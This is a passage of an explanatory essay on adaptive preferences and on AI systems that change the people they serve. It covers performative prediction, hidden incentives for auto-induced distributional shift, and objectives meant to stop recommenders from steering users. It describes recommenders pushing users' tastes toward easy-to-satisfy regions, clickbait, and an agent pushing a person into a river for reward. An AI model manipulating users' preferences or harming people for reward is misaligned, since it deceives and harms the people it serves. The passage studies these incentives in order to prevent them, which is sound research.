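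Her main reply is that the list guarantees opportunities and leaves people free not to use them. In an example she borrows from Sen, one person is fasting and another is starving. Both are short of food, but only the fasting person could choose to eat. A government that follows the list must make food available, but it may not force the fasting person to eat. As exceptions, Nussbaum would let governments require children to attend school, since they need an education to have choices as adults, and forbid people to sell themselves into slavery.

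She also points to Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil and in some respects wished to return to it. When a political group asked her to support making the veil compulsory, Khala strongly opposed the idea. So a person can prefer a traditional life and still want other women to have the choice.

This reply works for a heater in a private home, which the occupant can switch off. It works less well for a shared office, where everyone gets the same air. A minimum temperature there applies to people who would rather be cooler, and desk fans only partly restore their choice.

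According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, the philosopher Alison Jaggar criticises Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power. Nussbaum answers the charge of cultural imposition by saying that she revised the list after discussions across cultures, including with women's groups, and that people may still contest any item. She adds that Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, used the same idea against colonial rule when he wrote that Indians had come to accept a servant's place in their own country.

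The American philosopher Serene Khader would give the people concerned a larger role. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she considers a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and they might change it after scrutiny and some experience of better conditions. She deliberately leaves the idea of flourishing vague, for aid workers and the people they want to help to define together. This is her answer to the charges of paternalism and cultural imposition.

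Khader also warns that outsiders may see deformed preferences where there are none, either by mistaking an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one or by mistaking a forced trade-off for a preference. She gives the example of a woman who risks HIV infection because she could lose her husband's income and her physical safety if she refused him. The woman doesn't want the risk, and her situation needs to change. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) similarly argues that the whole literature on adaptive preferences relies on a questionable idea of what a preference is. A person who accepts the best of several bad options may still prefer something better that nobody has offered. Thermostat data has the same weakness. The log looks the same whether a household sets its heating to 12 °C because it likes cool rooms or because it is saving money for food.

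Khader admits that her method has a gap, because some people may not prefer flourishing even after discussion and experience of better conditions. The reviewer suggests that intervention could still be justified if their preferences help to keep others oppressed. If their preferences harm nobody else, anyone applying a fixed standard has to either set it aside or override those preferences.

### What can stay fixed

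A fixed standard is easiest to defend when others can check whether it has been met without asking if the person is pleased, and when the person can decline what it provides. Clean water, safe wiring and the ability to read largely meet both conditions. Alice's diet can be measured no matter how calm she feels about it, but she must be able to drop the programme if, after thinking it over, she no longer wants it.

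For Derek, a designer could guarantee the opportunity to write by giving him time and training. The assistant would then have no reason to push him into becoming a poet or to keep him one. For Bob, the list includes the ability to think and reason, so a designer might require that he can always find other sources and assess them. This case is harder because people will disagree about whether he has lost that ability or has only reached conclusions they reject. A standard that also fixed his beliefs would override him in the name of protecting his judgement.

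Tastes make poor fixed targets. A music service can keep slow songs easy to find, but if it keeps playing last year's favourites to someone who has tired of them, it puts a record of their old tastes ahead of what they want now. An office manager can rule out unsafe temperatures and provide fans, but if 25 °C and 27 °C are both safe, the manager can't use a health limit or Nussbaum's list of capabilities to choose between them.

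## The view that retraining should reach a stable point

An engineer might say that nobody needs to choose between 25 °C and 27 °C in advance, because the office manager can keep adjusting the setting to the latest votes until it stops changing. On this view, induced drift is a feedback loop, and the right target is wherever the loop settles.

The question of whether such loops can settle is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because people act on a published forecast and so change what happens. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in 1954, and Herbert Simon in work on election forecasts, argued that a forecast can come true even when people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the argument with a drawing. Suppose a pollster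 publishes a party's expected share of the vote, and the actual share depends on the published one without sudden jumps. On a square graph of actual against published share, the curve runs from the left edge to the right edge, so it must cross or touch the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. If the pollster publishes the share at that point, the forecast comes true.

### Stable points and optima

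Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought this idea into machine learning in an earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let m stand for a model's parameters, z for one person's data and ℓ(z; m) for the model's loss on that person. The distribution map D gives, for each m, the population D(m) that results from using the model. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the population it produces:

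PR(m) = E[ℓ(z; m)], with z drawn from D(m)

Companies usually cope with changing data by retraining. In the idealised version, repeated risk minimisation, each new model minimises the average loss on the population that the last one produced:

mₜ₊₁ = the m that minimises E[ℓ(z; m)], with z drawn from D(mₜ)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best model for the population it produces. A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk. To find a performative optimum, a designer has to compare models on the different populations they produce. In the office model, the controller that re-measures every week settles at a stable point and the planning controller at a performative optimum.

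### A coin that responds to forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Each coin has a visible mark X, either +1 or −1, and lands heads with probability

1/2 + μX + εmX

The model forecasts 1/2 + mX, and its loss is the squared error. μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects it.

With no feedback the bias is μ, so ordinary learning gives m = μ. Using that model raises the bias to μ + εμ, and the next round of training catches up. Retraining stops changing the model when m = μ + εm, which gives m = μ/(1 − ε). The performative risk works out as 1/4 − 2μm + (1 − 2ε)m², which is lowest at m = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, the results for a coin marked +1 are:

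| Model | Formula for m | m | Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | μ | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable point | μ/(1 − ε) | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performative optimum | μ/(1 − 2ε) | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Only the stable model forecasts correctly. The optimal model overstates the bias by more than six points, but it has the lowest loss because overstating the bias makes the coin more lopsided, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

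### Why retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- The loss is smooth, meaning that its slope with respect to m changes by at most β for each unit of change in m or in the data.
- The loss is strongly convex. Plotted against m, it forms a bowl whose slope rises by at least γ for each unit of m.
- The sensitivity of the distribution map, ε, is below γ/β. Changing m by one unit moves the population by at most ε, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that the data would have to shift to turn one population into the other.

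If two models are one unit apart, their populations differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most βε. Each bowl's slope rises by at least γ per unit, so the lowest points of the two bowls are at most βε/γ apart. If that number is below 1, a round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Such a map is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has exactly one fixed point, which repeated application approaches from any start. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so each round cuts the distance to the stable point to a fifth, and m goes from 0.20 to 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25.

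If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to reach a stable point. Suppose the model predicts the number m and the outcome is always 1 + εm. Retraining then replaces m with 1 + εm. If ε is 0.5, the prediction settles at 2, but if ε is 1, it rises by 1 every round.

There may be no stable point if the outcome jumps suddenly as the model's prediction changes. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 when the model predicts less than 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 with each retraining. Traffic can behave a little like this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert who all take the route their navigation service predicts will be fastest, and so block it.

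Retraining can also fail to settle when the loss isn't bowl-shaped. If the loss is βzm, a straight line in m, and z equals εm with m between −1 and 1, then 0 is a stable point. But from any other start, retraining jumps between −1 and 1, however small ε is.

### Stability on average

Many real systems don't meet these conditions. For example, a school that helps pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off creates a jump at that cut-off. Anagnostides and colleagues showed in 2026 that finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable once the sensitivity exceeds the limit.

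In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the conditions by using a mixture of models. They study online algorithms, which update a model as each piece of data arrives. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss the best single model would have had on the same data. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many standard methods achieve this, including gradient descent on convex losses, even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the loss. The same guarantee covers people who respond to a model, because they are no harder to handle than that opponent.

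Farina and Perdomo can therefore prove a result for every distribution map, provided the loss is bounded. Take the T models that the algorithm produced and use one of them at random for each prediction. On average over the data the algorithm might have seen, this mixture satisfies

E[ℓ(z; m)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; m′)] + regret/T, for every single model m′

where m comes from the mixture and z from D(m). In words, no single model would have done noticeably better on the populations that the mixture produced. The rival m′ never faces the population that it would produce itself.

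In their version of the alternating example, the learner retrains on all past data instead of only the latest. If the first model predicts 0, the next ones predict 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5, and the predictions converge to 1/2. About half the outcomes are then 0 and half are 1, and no fixed prediction beats 1/2.

Farina and Perdomo conclude that common algorithms naturally prevent runaway feedback loops. The theorem shows that the learner ends up with almost no reason to switch to another model, but it doesn't limit how much the people change before that or show whether they end up better or worse off.

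### Echo chambers

Anyone can test whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use, training the best model on those data and checking whether the new model does better on them. At a stable point it does not, so the data give no reason to change the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call echo chambers "an apt metaphor" for this, because people in an echo chamber hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. In the extreme case where people come to want exactly what they get, every model is a stable point with zero loss.

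Bob's case has two stable points, always showing him conspiracy content and never showing it, because each policy leads Bob to prefer it. Which one retraining reaches depends on where the system starts, and stability gives a designer no reason to choose one over the other.

The performative optimum does settle the choice between them, but for a questionable reason. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model into its loss on the current population and the change in loss as the population moves. They call reducing the first part learning and reducing the second steering. For the coin, switching from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss on the current coins by 0.007, then lowers it by 0.011 as the coins become more lopsided, so the whole improvement comes from steering. A lender's forecasts would likewise become more accurate if high interest rates pushed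 nearly all of its doubtful borrowers into default.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable points and optima are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data and the loss is strongly convex. This bound is small when people respond weakly, but otherwise it can be large enough to cover every available model. Suppose a music service chooses a mix m between −1 (all quiet songs) and 1 (all loud songs). The listener's taste z moves to 0.75m, and the loss is m² − 2zm, so an extreme mix has a high loss unless taste has moved the same way. Retraining sets the mix equal to the latest taste, so the mix shrinks by a quarter each round and settles at 0, an even balance. All three conditions for convergence hold, but the performative risk is −0.5m², which is highest at 0 and lowest at the two extremes. The extremes are 1 away from the stable point, within the 1.5 that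 the bound allows.

Retraining has therefore found the worst mix by its own measure. Many people would still prefer that mix to a service that turns listeners into fans of nothing but loud music. Their reason would have to be that the service shouldn't steer tastes this way, and the loss function includes no penalty for doing so.

### People who carry their history with them

The basic framework assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same population. An office set to 25 °C violates this assumption because staff who have spent years at 22 °C will vote differently from staff who have spent years at 28 °C.

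Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next population from both the current population d and the model:

next d = Tr(d; m)

A stable point becomes a stable pair of a population and a model. The model is the best one for that population, and using it leaves the population unchanged. Brown and colleagues define the optimum as the model with the lowest loss on the population that would result from using it for ever.

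Convergence is harder to guarantee when the population also depends on its own past state. If ε now limits the effect of both the old population and the model on the new population, Brown and colleagues' guarantee requires ε(1 + β/γ) to be below 1. When β and γ are equal, ε must be below 1/2 instead of below 1. In their example, the population is a single number d, the model's prediction of it is m, and d becomes 1 + εd + εm after each round. With ε = 0.6, retraining takes m from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and it never settles. Without the memory term εd, m would settle at 2.5.

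Retraining can also treat people unequally before it reaches a stable pair. Brown and colleagues simulated credit scoring with three groups of applicants, one of which reacted to each new scoring rule at once while the others reacted one or two rounds late. The groups had identical finances at the start, and all three eventually received favourable predictions at the same rate. But over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37% more of them than the slowest, a difference that cannot be detected from the stable pair alone.

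Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that people follow a fixed transition map, or to check how sensitive the map is. Farina and Perdomo drop the map and let each population depend in any way on all the models used so far. Any online algorithm with sublinear regret then produces what they call a stable sequence, in which the models' average loss is, in the long run, no higher than that of the best single model on the same data. This guarantee doesn't mean that retraining reaches a stable point, because the population could keep drifting forever while the sequence still counted as stable.

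### When the system acts step by step

A recommender or heating controller takes many actions in a row, which the methods above don't model directly. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) lets the choice of policy change both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. A policy is stable if it is the best response to the environment it brings about, and optimal if it yields the most reward once its effect on the environment is counted.

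One of their examples has a single state and two actions, which we can think of as playing a slow song or a loud one. If the service plays slow songs a fraction q of the time, a slow song earns 1/2 − εq and a loud one earns 1/2 + εq. The loud song scores higher whenever q is above zero, so retraining removes slow songs entirely and leaves an average reward of 1/2. The optimum is to play slow songs a quarter of the time, which would earn 1/2 + ε/8 because playing some slow songs raises the reward for loud ones. If the rewards measure enjoyment, the listener would be better off with this mix, but retraining misses it because it treats the listener's reactions as fixed.

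Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The required penalty can be enormous. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.99, fixed transition probabilities and a reward sensitivity of only 0.01, its weight must exceed about 760 million. The total discounted reward can't exceed 100 if each step earns at most 1, so the penalty would far outweigh the reward. Retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the approach to problems with too many states to list, if they have a suitable linear structure.

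The unconditional result for online algorithms carries over only in part. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no other policy would earn more, on average, in the environments that the mixture produces. It is locally stable if no change of policy looks better when each state is weighted by how often the current policies visit it. An online algorithm can always reach local stability, but Mandal constructs a case in which every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

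The difference matters for tastes that take time to acquire. Suppose a listener would love jazz after twenty albums, but the service rarely plays more than one. The local test then gives almost no weight to states in which the listener has heard nineteen albums, so the service can pass it without ever detecting that the listener would come to love jazz.

### Why settle for stability?

Defenders can reply that stability is the most a designer can reach without experimenting on people. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), most work in the field aims for stability because finding the optimum requires much stricter conditions. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a designer can certify a stable point from one population, but certifying an optimum requires knowing how people would respond to every other model. To learn this, a bank would have to try lending rules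 it expects to be bad. Retraining doesn't require such trials and isn't meant to change anyone, but it can still change people a lot by accident, as the weekly re-measuring controller does when people adapt almost fully.

Another reply is to limit a firm's ability to steer people instead of changing its objective. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that it could cause with the actions available to it. Under suitable conditions, the most a firm can gain by steering is proportional to this power. In a simple model of competition, a monopoly has the most power and two firms with interchangeable services have none. This suggests that regulators could reduce steering by making it easy to switch between services. Easier switching would help users of a traffic app more than office staff, who can't switch to another thermostat.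 Competition also offers less protection if every music service retrains on the same listeners, because together the services could shift tastes that none could shift alone.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) rejects the search for equilibrium and calls for continuous institutional engagement. A defender of equilibrium could accept part of this and treat stability as a technical minimum, while people outside the retraining loop judge whether the stable point is acceptable. Those judging would need to know how much of the change in the people being measured was due to the system.

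### Detecting induced drift

An institution can look for effects of its predictions on people's outcomes if it records both, along with people's features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that treats the prediction as one more input when learning to forecast the outcome. If two similar pupils received different risk scores, a difference in their outcomes may reflect the scores' effect. This works if the institution randomised some predictions suitably, or if the predictions fall into a few categories. It can fail when the score is a smooth, fixed function of the features, because similar pupils then always receive similar scores. Perdomo and colleagues used the method to test whether Wisconsin's warning system for school dropout affects the outcomes it predicts.

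Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues designed a more active test, CheckerBoard, in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024). It divides the range of one feature, such as income, into blocks and gives everyone in a block the same label, regardless of what a trained model would have predicted. After a set number of cases, it swaps the labels. If approving loans for people in one income band attracts similar applicants, their number should grow while that band is labelled for approval. A statistical test then compares the changes for correctly and incorrectly labelled cases.

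In simulations, CheckerBoard usually distinguished drift caused by predictions (performative drift) from drift with outside causes, unless sudden outside changes came more often than the label swaps. When predictions had no effect, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs. The researchers also added artificial drift to three existing datasets. The test almost always detected all but the weakest drift in two of them, but it failed on the third, a credit card fraud dataset in which only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. They found no real data with known performative drift for testing it, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map.

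Ordinary monitoring can miss the problem. Gower-Winter and colleagues found that a standard detector, which flags rising error rates, detected nothing in any of their scenarios, because this kind of feedback can make a model more accurate. A detector that didn't depend on rising errors worked well when the model caused drift, but it couldn't identify the cause. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) notes that in medicine even an accurate model can have unwanted effects, and earlier work found that naive updating can make performance worse. For example, if doctors treat the patients that a model marks as high-risk and those patients recover, a retrained model may learn to rate similar patients as low-risk.

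Gower-Winter and colleagues found that a test has to catch performative drift before the model reaches a stable state, since the population then stops changing. This is a problem for anyone who wants retraining to settle, because an institution can then learn what its model did only by disturbing the loop again. With CheckerBoard, that means deliberately giving some people the wrong label. A bank, for example, would have to refuse loans to people it expects to repay them.

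## The view that the system should have no incentive to change people

A music service might leave its listeners' tastes alone if it had nothing to gain from changing them. Some researchers therefore look for objectives that let people change but don't reward the system for changing them. A designer who finds one doesn't have to decide which tastes are good. This differs from rewarding a system for keeping people as they are. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that people also change their minds because of good arguments and evidence, and that a system shouldn't work to prevent that.

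### Scoring by how people would have developed

One such objective, which Carroll and colleagues call natural-shifts reward, scores each step by the reward functions that the person would have had without the system:

U_NS = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with t running from 0 to H − 1

Here π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, so P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) is the chance that the person would be in state θ at step t under the inaction baseline. The system can't affect these probabilities, so, as with initial reward, it gains nothing by making the person easier to please.

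If Bob starts in his natural state, he would stay there without the system, so the system never shows him conspiracy content. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, he would return to his natural state if the system did nothing for one step. The system therefore earns 100 by showing him the content at the first step but would lose 100 by showing it at any later step, so it shows the content once and stops. Optimising his initial reward instead would have kept him a conspiracy theorist permanently.

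The result depends on when the forecast starts. Suppose the system makes a new plan at every step and forecasts from Bob's state at that moment. Influenced Bob judges the first step of each new plan, so the system shows him the content, which keeps him influenced for the next plan. Carroll and colleagues find that with this kind of replanning, Bob stays influenced forever. To avoid this, the forecast has to start from a fixed date, such as the day before the system was switched on, but it becomes harder to check as that date recedes.

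Natural-shifts reward gives the wrong result for Derek, the reluctant poet, even with a fixed date. Without his assistant, he would have kept his ambition, so his natural reward function is the same as his initial one. So the assistant still makes him unhappy as a side effect of getting him to write.

### Leaving people's development unchanged

To rule out side effects too, Carroll and colleagues consider a constraint. Constrained real-time reward lets the person's current self judge each step, but it allows only policies that leave the person's development as it would have been:

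maximise E[Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

Requiring that the system have no incentive to change people protects Derek, because any policy that makes him a poet violates the requirement. It also stops the system from nudging Diana to exercise, because the nudge changes how she feels about nudges. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

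This constraint can be severe. In the office model, the comfort temperature responds to every thermostat setting if people adapt at all, so the controller can leave the comfort temperature's development unchanged only by copying the baseline setting exactly every week. If the thermostat would otherwise have stayed at 22 °C, the controller must keep it there and therefore serves no purpose.

The constraint is also looser than it looks, because it compares probabilities. Suppose a listener has an even chance of coming to love jazz or folk. A service that picked one by coin toss and steered the listener toward it would satisfy the constraint, even though the service had decided the outcome.

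### Cutting the path through the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) begins by dividing the world into delicate and robust parts. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by acting on it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. The rest is robust, and designers can, as usual, reward a system for changing it.

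The argument uses a causal diagram. For a music service, the diagram has four boxes labelled "action", "playlist", "tastes" and "reward". Arrows run from the action to the playlist and to the tastes, and from each of these to the reward. Another arrow runs from the playlist to the tastes, because people come to like what they hear. The service can therefore raise its reward by matching songs to the listener's tastes or by changing those tastes. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over the tastes if it could earn a different reward by setting them independently. A diagram permits such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the action through the tastes to the reward.

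A path-specific objective deletes the arrows that lead into the listener's tastes, but only for calculating the score. The designer first picks a default action and works out how the tastes would develop under it. The designer then scores each possible action using the playlist it would produce and the tastes the default would have produced. The service picks the action with the highest score. The listener's real tastes still respond to the music, but that response doesn't affect the score.

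Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default tastes:

- simulate how they would develop under a default policy that the designer trusts
- use a rule for how tastes usually change, without modelling any policy
- freeze them at a recorded value, such as their value at the start.

The first approach is close to natural-shifts reward, and freezing the listener's tastes at the start is close to initial reward. The first approach is the most principled, but it needs a good simulator. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the required quantity without further assumptions, because it combines the playlist from one course of action with the tastes the same listener would have had under another.

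In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as though the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If it knocks the person in by accident, it takes the short path because the way is clear. This is why its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43 when Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random 10% of the time. They present this as useful flexibility, but the agent also has no reason to pull the person out of the river. Similarly, a service built this way would have no reason to undo a change in taste that it had caused by mistake.

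The approach is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that actions which don't aim to change it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already withstand pressure from many directions. Stability is hard to prove, though one bad outcome is enough to show that something is unstable.

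They also tested the method on simulated news readers who, by assumption, become more interested in whatever they see. All three ways of estimating the default tastes slowed the drift in readers' interests but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it showed people the same topics more often.

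In an office whose occupants adapt almost fully, even the controller that re-measures comfort every week shifts them by several degrees, although this is not its objective. The office is therefore unstable by this standard.

### Putting a price on estimated shifts

A designer could instead estimate how much a system would change people and penalise it for that change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) does this using a recommender's existing records of what it offered each user and what the user chose.

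Nobody can observe tastes directly, so the method assumes that a user is more likely to pick an item the more it suits their current tastes. A neural network uses a user's history to estimate their tastes at the next step. Training adjusts the network until its estimates, combined with that assumption, predict the choices users made. To test a new recommender before release, the designer lets it offer items to a simulated user, draws a choice based on the estimated tastes, adds that choice to the history and repeats. After many runs, the designer has a forecast of how the new recommender would change people's tastes.

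The designer then compares the forecast with "safe shifts", changes that seem unlikely to be a problem. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use two references, the user's initial tastes and the tastes the user would develop with a recommender that picked items at random. They measure distance by engagement. If a user enjoys the chosen items but would have disliked them with either set of reference tastes, the recommender has moved the user a long way. The penalised objective at each step is

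E[r(uₜ) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(uₜ^random)]

where r is the engagement value of the chosen item, uₜ is the user's current tastes, u₀ is their initial tastes and uₜ^random is their tastes under the random recommender. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight.

The researchers simulated users whose tastes were easier to satisfy in some regions than in others, and gave the recommenders ten steps with each user. The table shows total engagement as judged by each set of tastes, for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users:

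| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by pushing users' tastes towards one region. With their original tastes, users would have got nothing from the items they ended up choosing. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which a company would notice. The penalised recommender predictably did better on the two reference scores, since its training rewarded them. More usefully, the results show that a long-horizon system can be trained to leave people's tastes closer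 to what they would otherwise have been than a myopic system does.

In practice, the designer would have to rely on the neural network's forecasts, which overrated the worst recommender. The unpenalised long-horizon system had a combined score of 7.17 when it was trained and judged entirely inside the learned simulation, but it scored only 3.36 with the true simulated users. The forecasts still ranked it below the penalised system, so they might be good enough for choosing between two recommenders but not for certifying that one is harmless. Real users' tastes probably also change in more complicated ways than the simulated users' tastes did.

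A large enough gain in engagement can outweigh a penalty for changing people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* instead proposes a limit, which it calls bounded influence. A policy is acceptable only if people's preferences stay within a set distance of where a reference policy would have taken them. The limit can apply to the speed of change as well as its size. Unlike constrained real-time reward, this approach leaves the system some room to act.

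### Short horizons

The bluntest proposal is myopic reward, under which the system picks the action with the highest expected R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) at the current step and gives no weight to later steps.

Myopic training removes slow influence because a system that trains on five steps at a time can't learn a strategy that needs twenty. It also removes influence that lowers reward now to raise it later. Converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist loses 100 points immediately, so a myopic system leaves him as he is. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, though, the system keeps him one, because he enjoys the content now. Myopia also makes a system less capable, since a myopic tutor would never set a dull exercise that made next week's lesson easier.

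However, some influence increases reward immediately, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of clickbait. Suppose a misleading headline earns 8 clicks today and an honest one earns 5, but misled readers lose trust and give only 1 click the next day, whichever headline they see. A service that maximises only today's clicks will choose the misleading headline. A service that plans for two days will run the honest one first, because 5 + 8 beats 8 + 1. It will then mislead its readers on the second day, because its plan ends there. A longer horizon helps here, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But because addiction takes time to develop, a longer horizon could also create an incentive to get people addicted.

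No single horizon length is safe in general. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system commits at the start either to doing nothing, which earns 1 point a step, or to influencing someone, which earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, then one point less on each later step. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who tested the system at 5 steps and again at 20 would find no incentive to influence anyone and might wrongly conclude that a 10-step horizon was safe. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the better choice keeps switching between odd and even horizons, however long they get.

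### How training can restore a long horizon

Even a system that chooses one step at a time can end up acting as if it planned ahead. Suppose a video service predicts how long each user will keep watching in the current session after a given recommendation, and always shows the video with the highest prediction. That prediction depends on everything the service will recommend later in the session. The service then collects data on the new behaviour, retrains the predictor and repeats. Carroll and colleagues show that this loop matches a standard reinforcement learning method called policy iteration, in which retraining evaluates the current policy and choosing the top prediction improves it. If the predictions are accurate enough and the way users respond to recommendations doesn't change, the service converges to the best policy for the whole session. Noisy predictions and other filters on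 what users see would weaken the effect, but nobody had measured by how much.

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. This includes induced drift in people's interests and changes in who uses the service. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm changes its own data by making collisions rarer. They call an incentive to cause a shift hidden if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it however long it trained, and revealed if it would. Developers may be relying on an incentive staying hidden without knowing that it exists.

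Researchers designed two simple tests to find out which training methods reveal a program's incentive to change what it predicts. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The program fails if it accepts a worse prediction now to make its later task easier.

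The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the present reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by one point. An agent that values only the present reward should therefore defect every time. Cooperation here represents investing in a change that brings reward later, so a supposedly myopic agent that cooperates has failed the test, even though cooperation sounds like the better behaviour.

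Agents with ordinary training almost always passed. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The reward and the learners' own short horizon were unchanged. The agents failed partly because the selection step compares results after several rounds, by which time the benefits of earlier cooperation have arrived. But agents failed even when selection happened after every round. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to be receiving the benefit at the moment of selection. Q-learning, a common method that uses no population, also failed in three of five runs, apparently because of the same correlation between successive moves.

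Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner gets the benefit of its investment. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, but with ten learners and selection after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work in their news recommender simulation, which Farquhar and colleagues later used. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, so testing a less accurate prototype would not have revealed this. Farquhar and colleagues found that context swapping slowed learning at first, which made the drift look smaller, but eventually led to more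 drift.

These are toy environments, built so that causing a shift would increase reward. But they show that inspecting a system's objective isn't enough to establish that the system is myopic. If a company ran several versions of a recommender for three months and kept the one with the most engagement, it would be selecting for engagement over three months, even if each version considered only the next click.

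### What counts as doing nothing

Natural-shifts reward, the constraint, the penalty and the best version of the path-specific objective all need an estimate of how people would have developed without the system. The inaction baseline is easy to define for Bob, whose system has an action called "do nothing", but harder to define for a news feed, which has to show its articles in some order.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ideally compare a recommender's users with people who could see all the content and had full control over how their tastes developed. Nobody can collect data from such people, so the researchers substituted a random feed. But in their simulation, the random feed also changed users' tastes, in roughly the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. In the 2024 clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues instead treat showing ordinary news as equivalent to doing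 nothing, reasoning that a feed ranked by readers' votes would probably show it. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

If an assistant stayed silent, its users would still get advice elsewhere. Alice might ask a friend or another company's chatbot about her diet. If that chatbot soothed her worries about unhealthy food, the Alice in the inaction baseline would be content with her diet, and an assistant scored by that Alice's judgements would have little reason to help her eat better.

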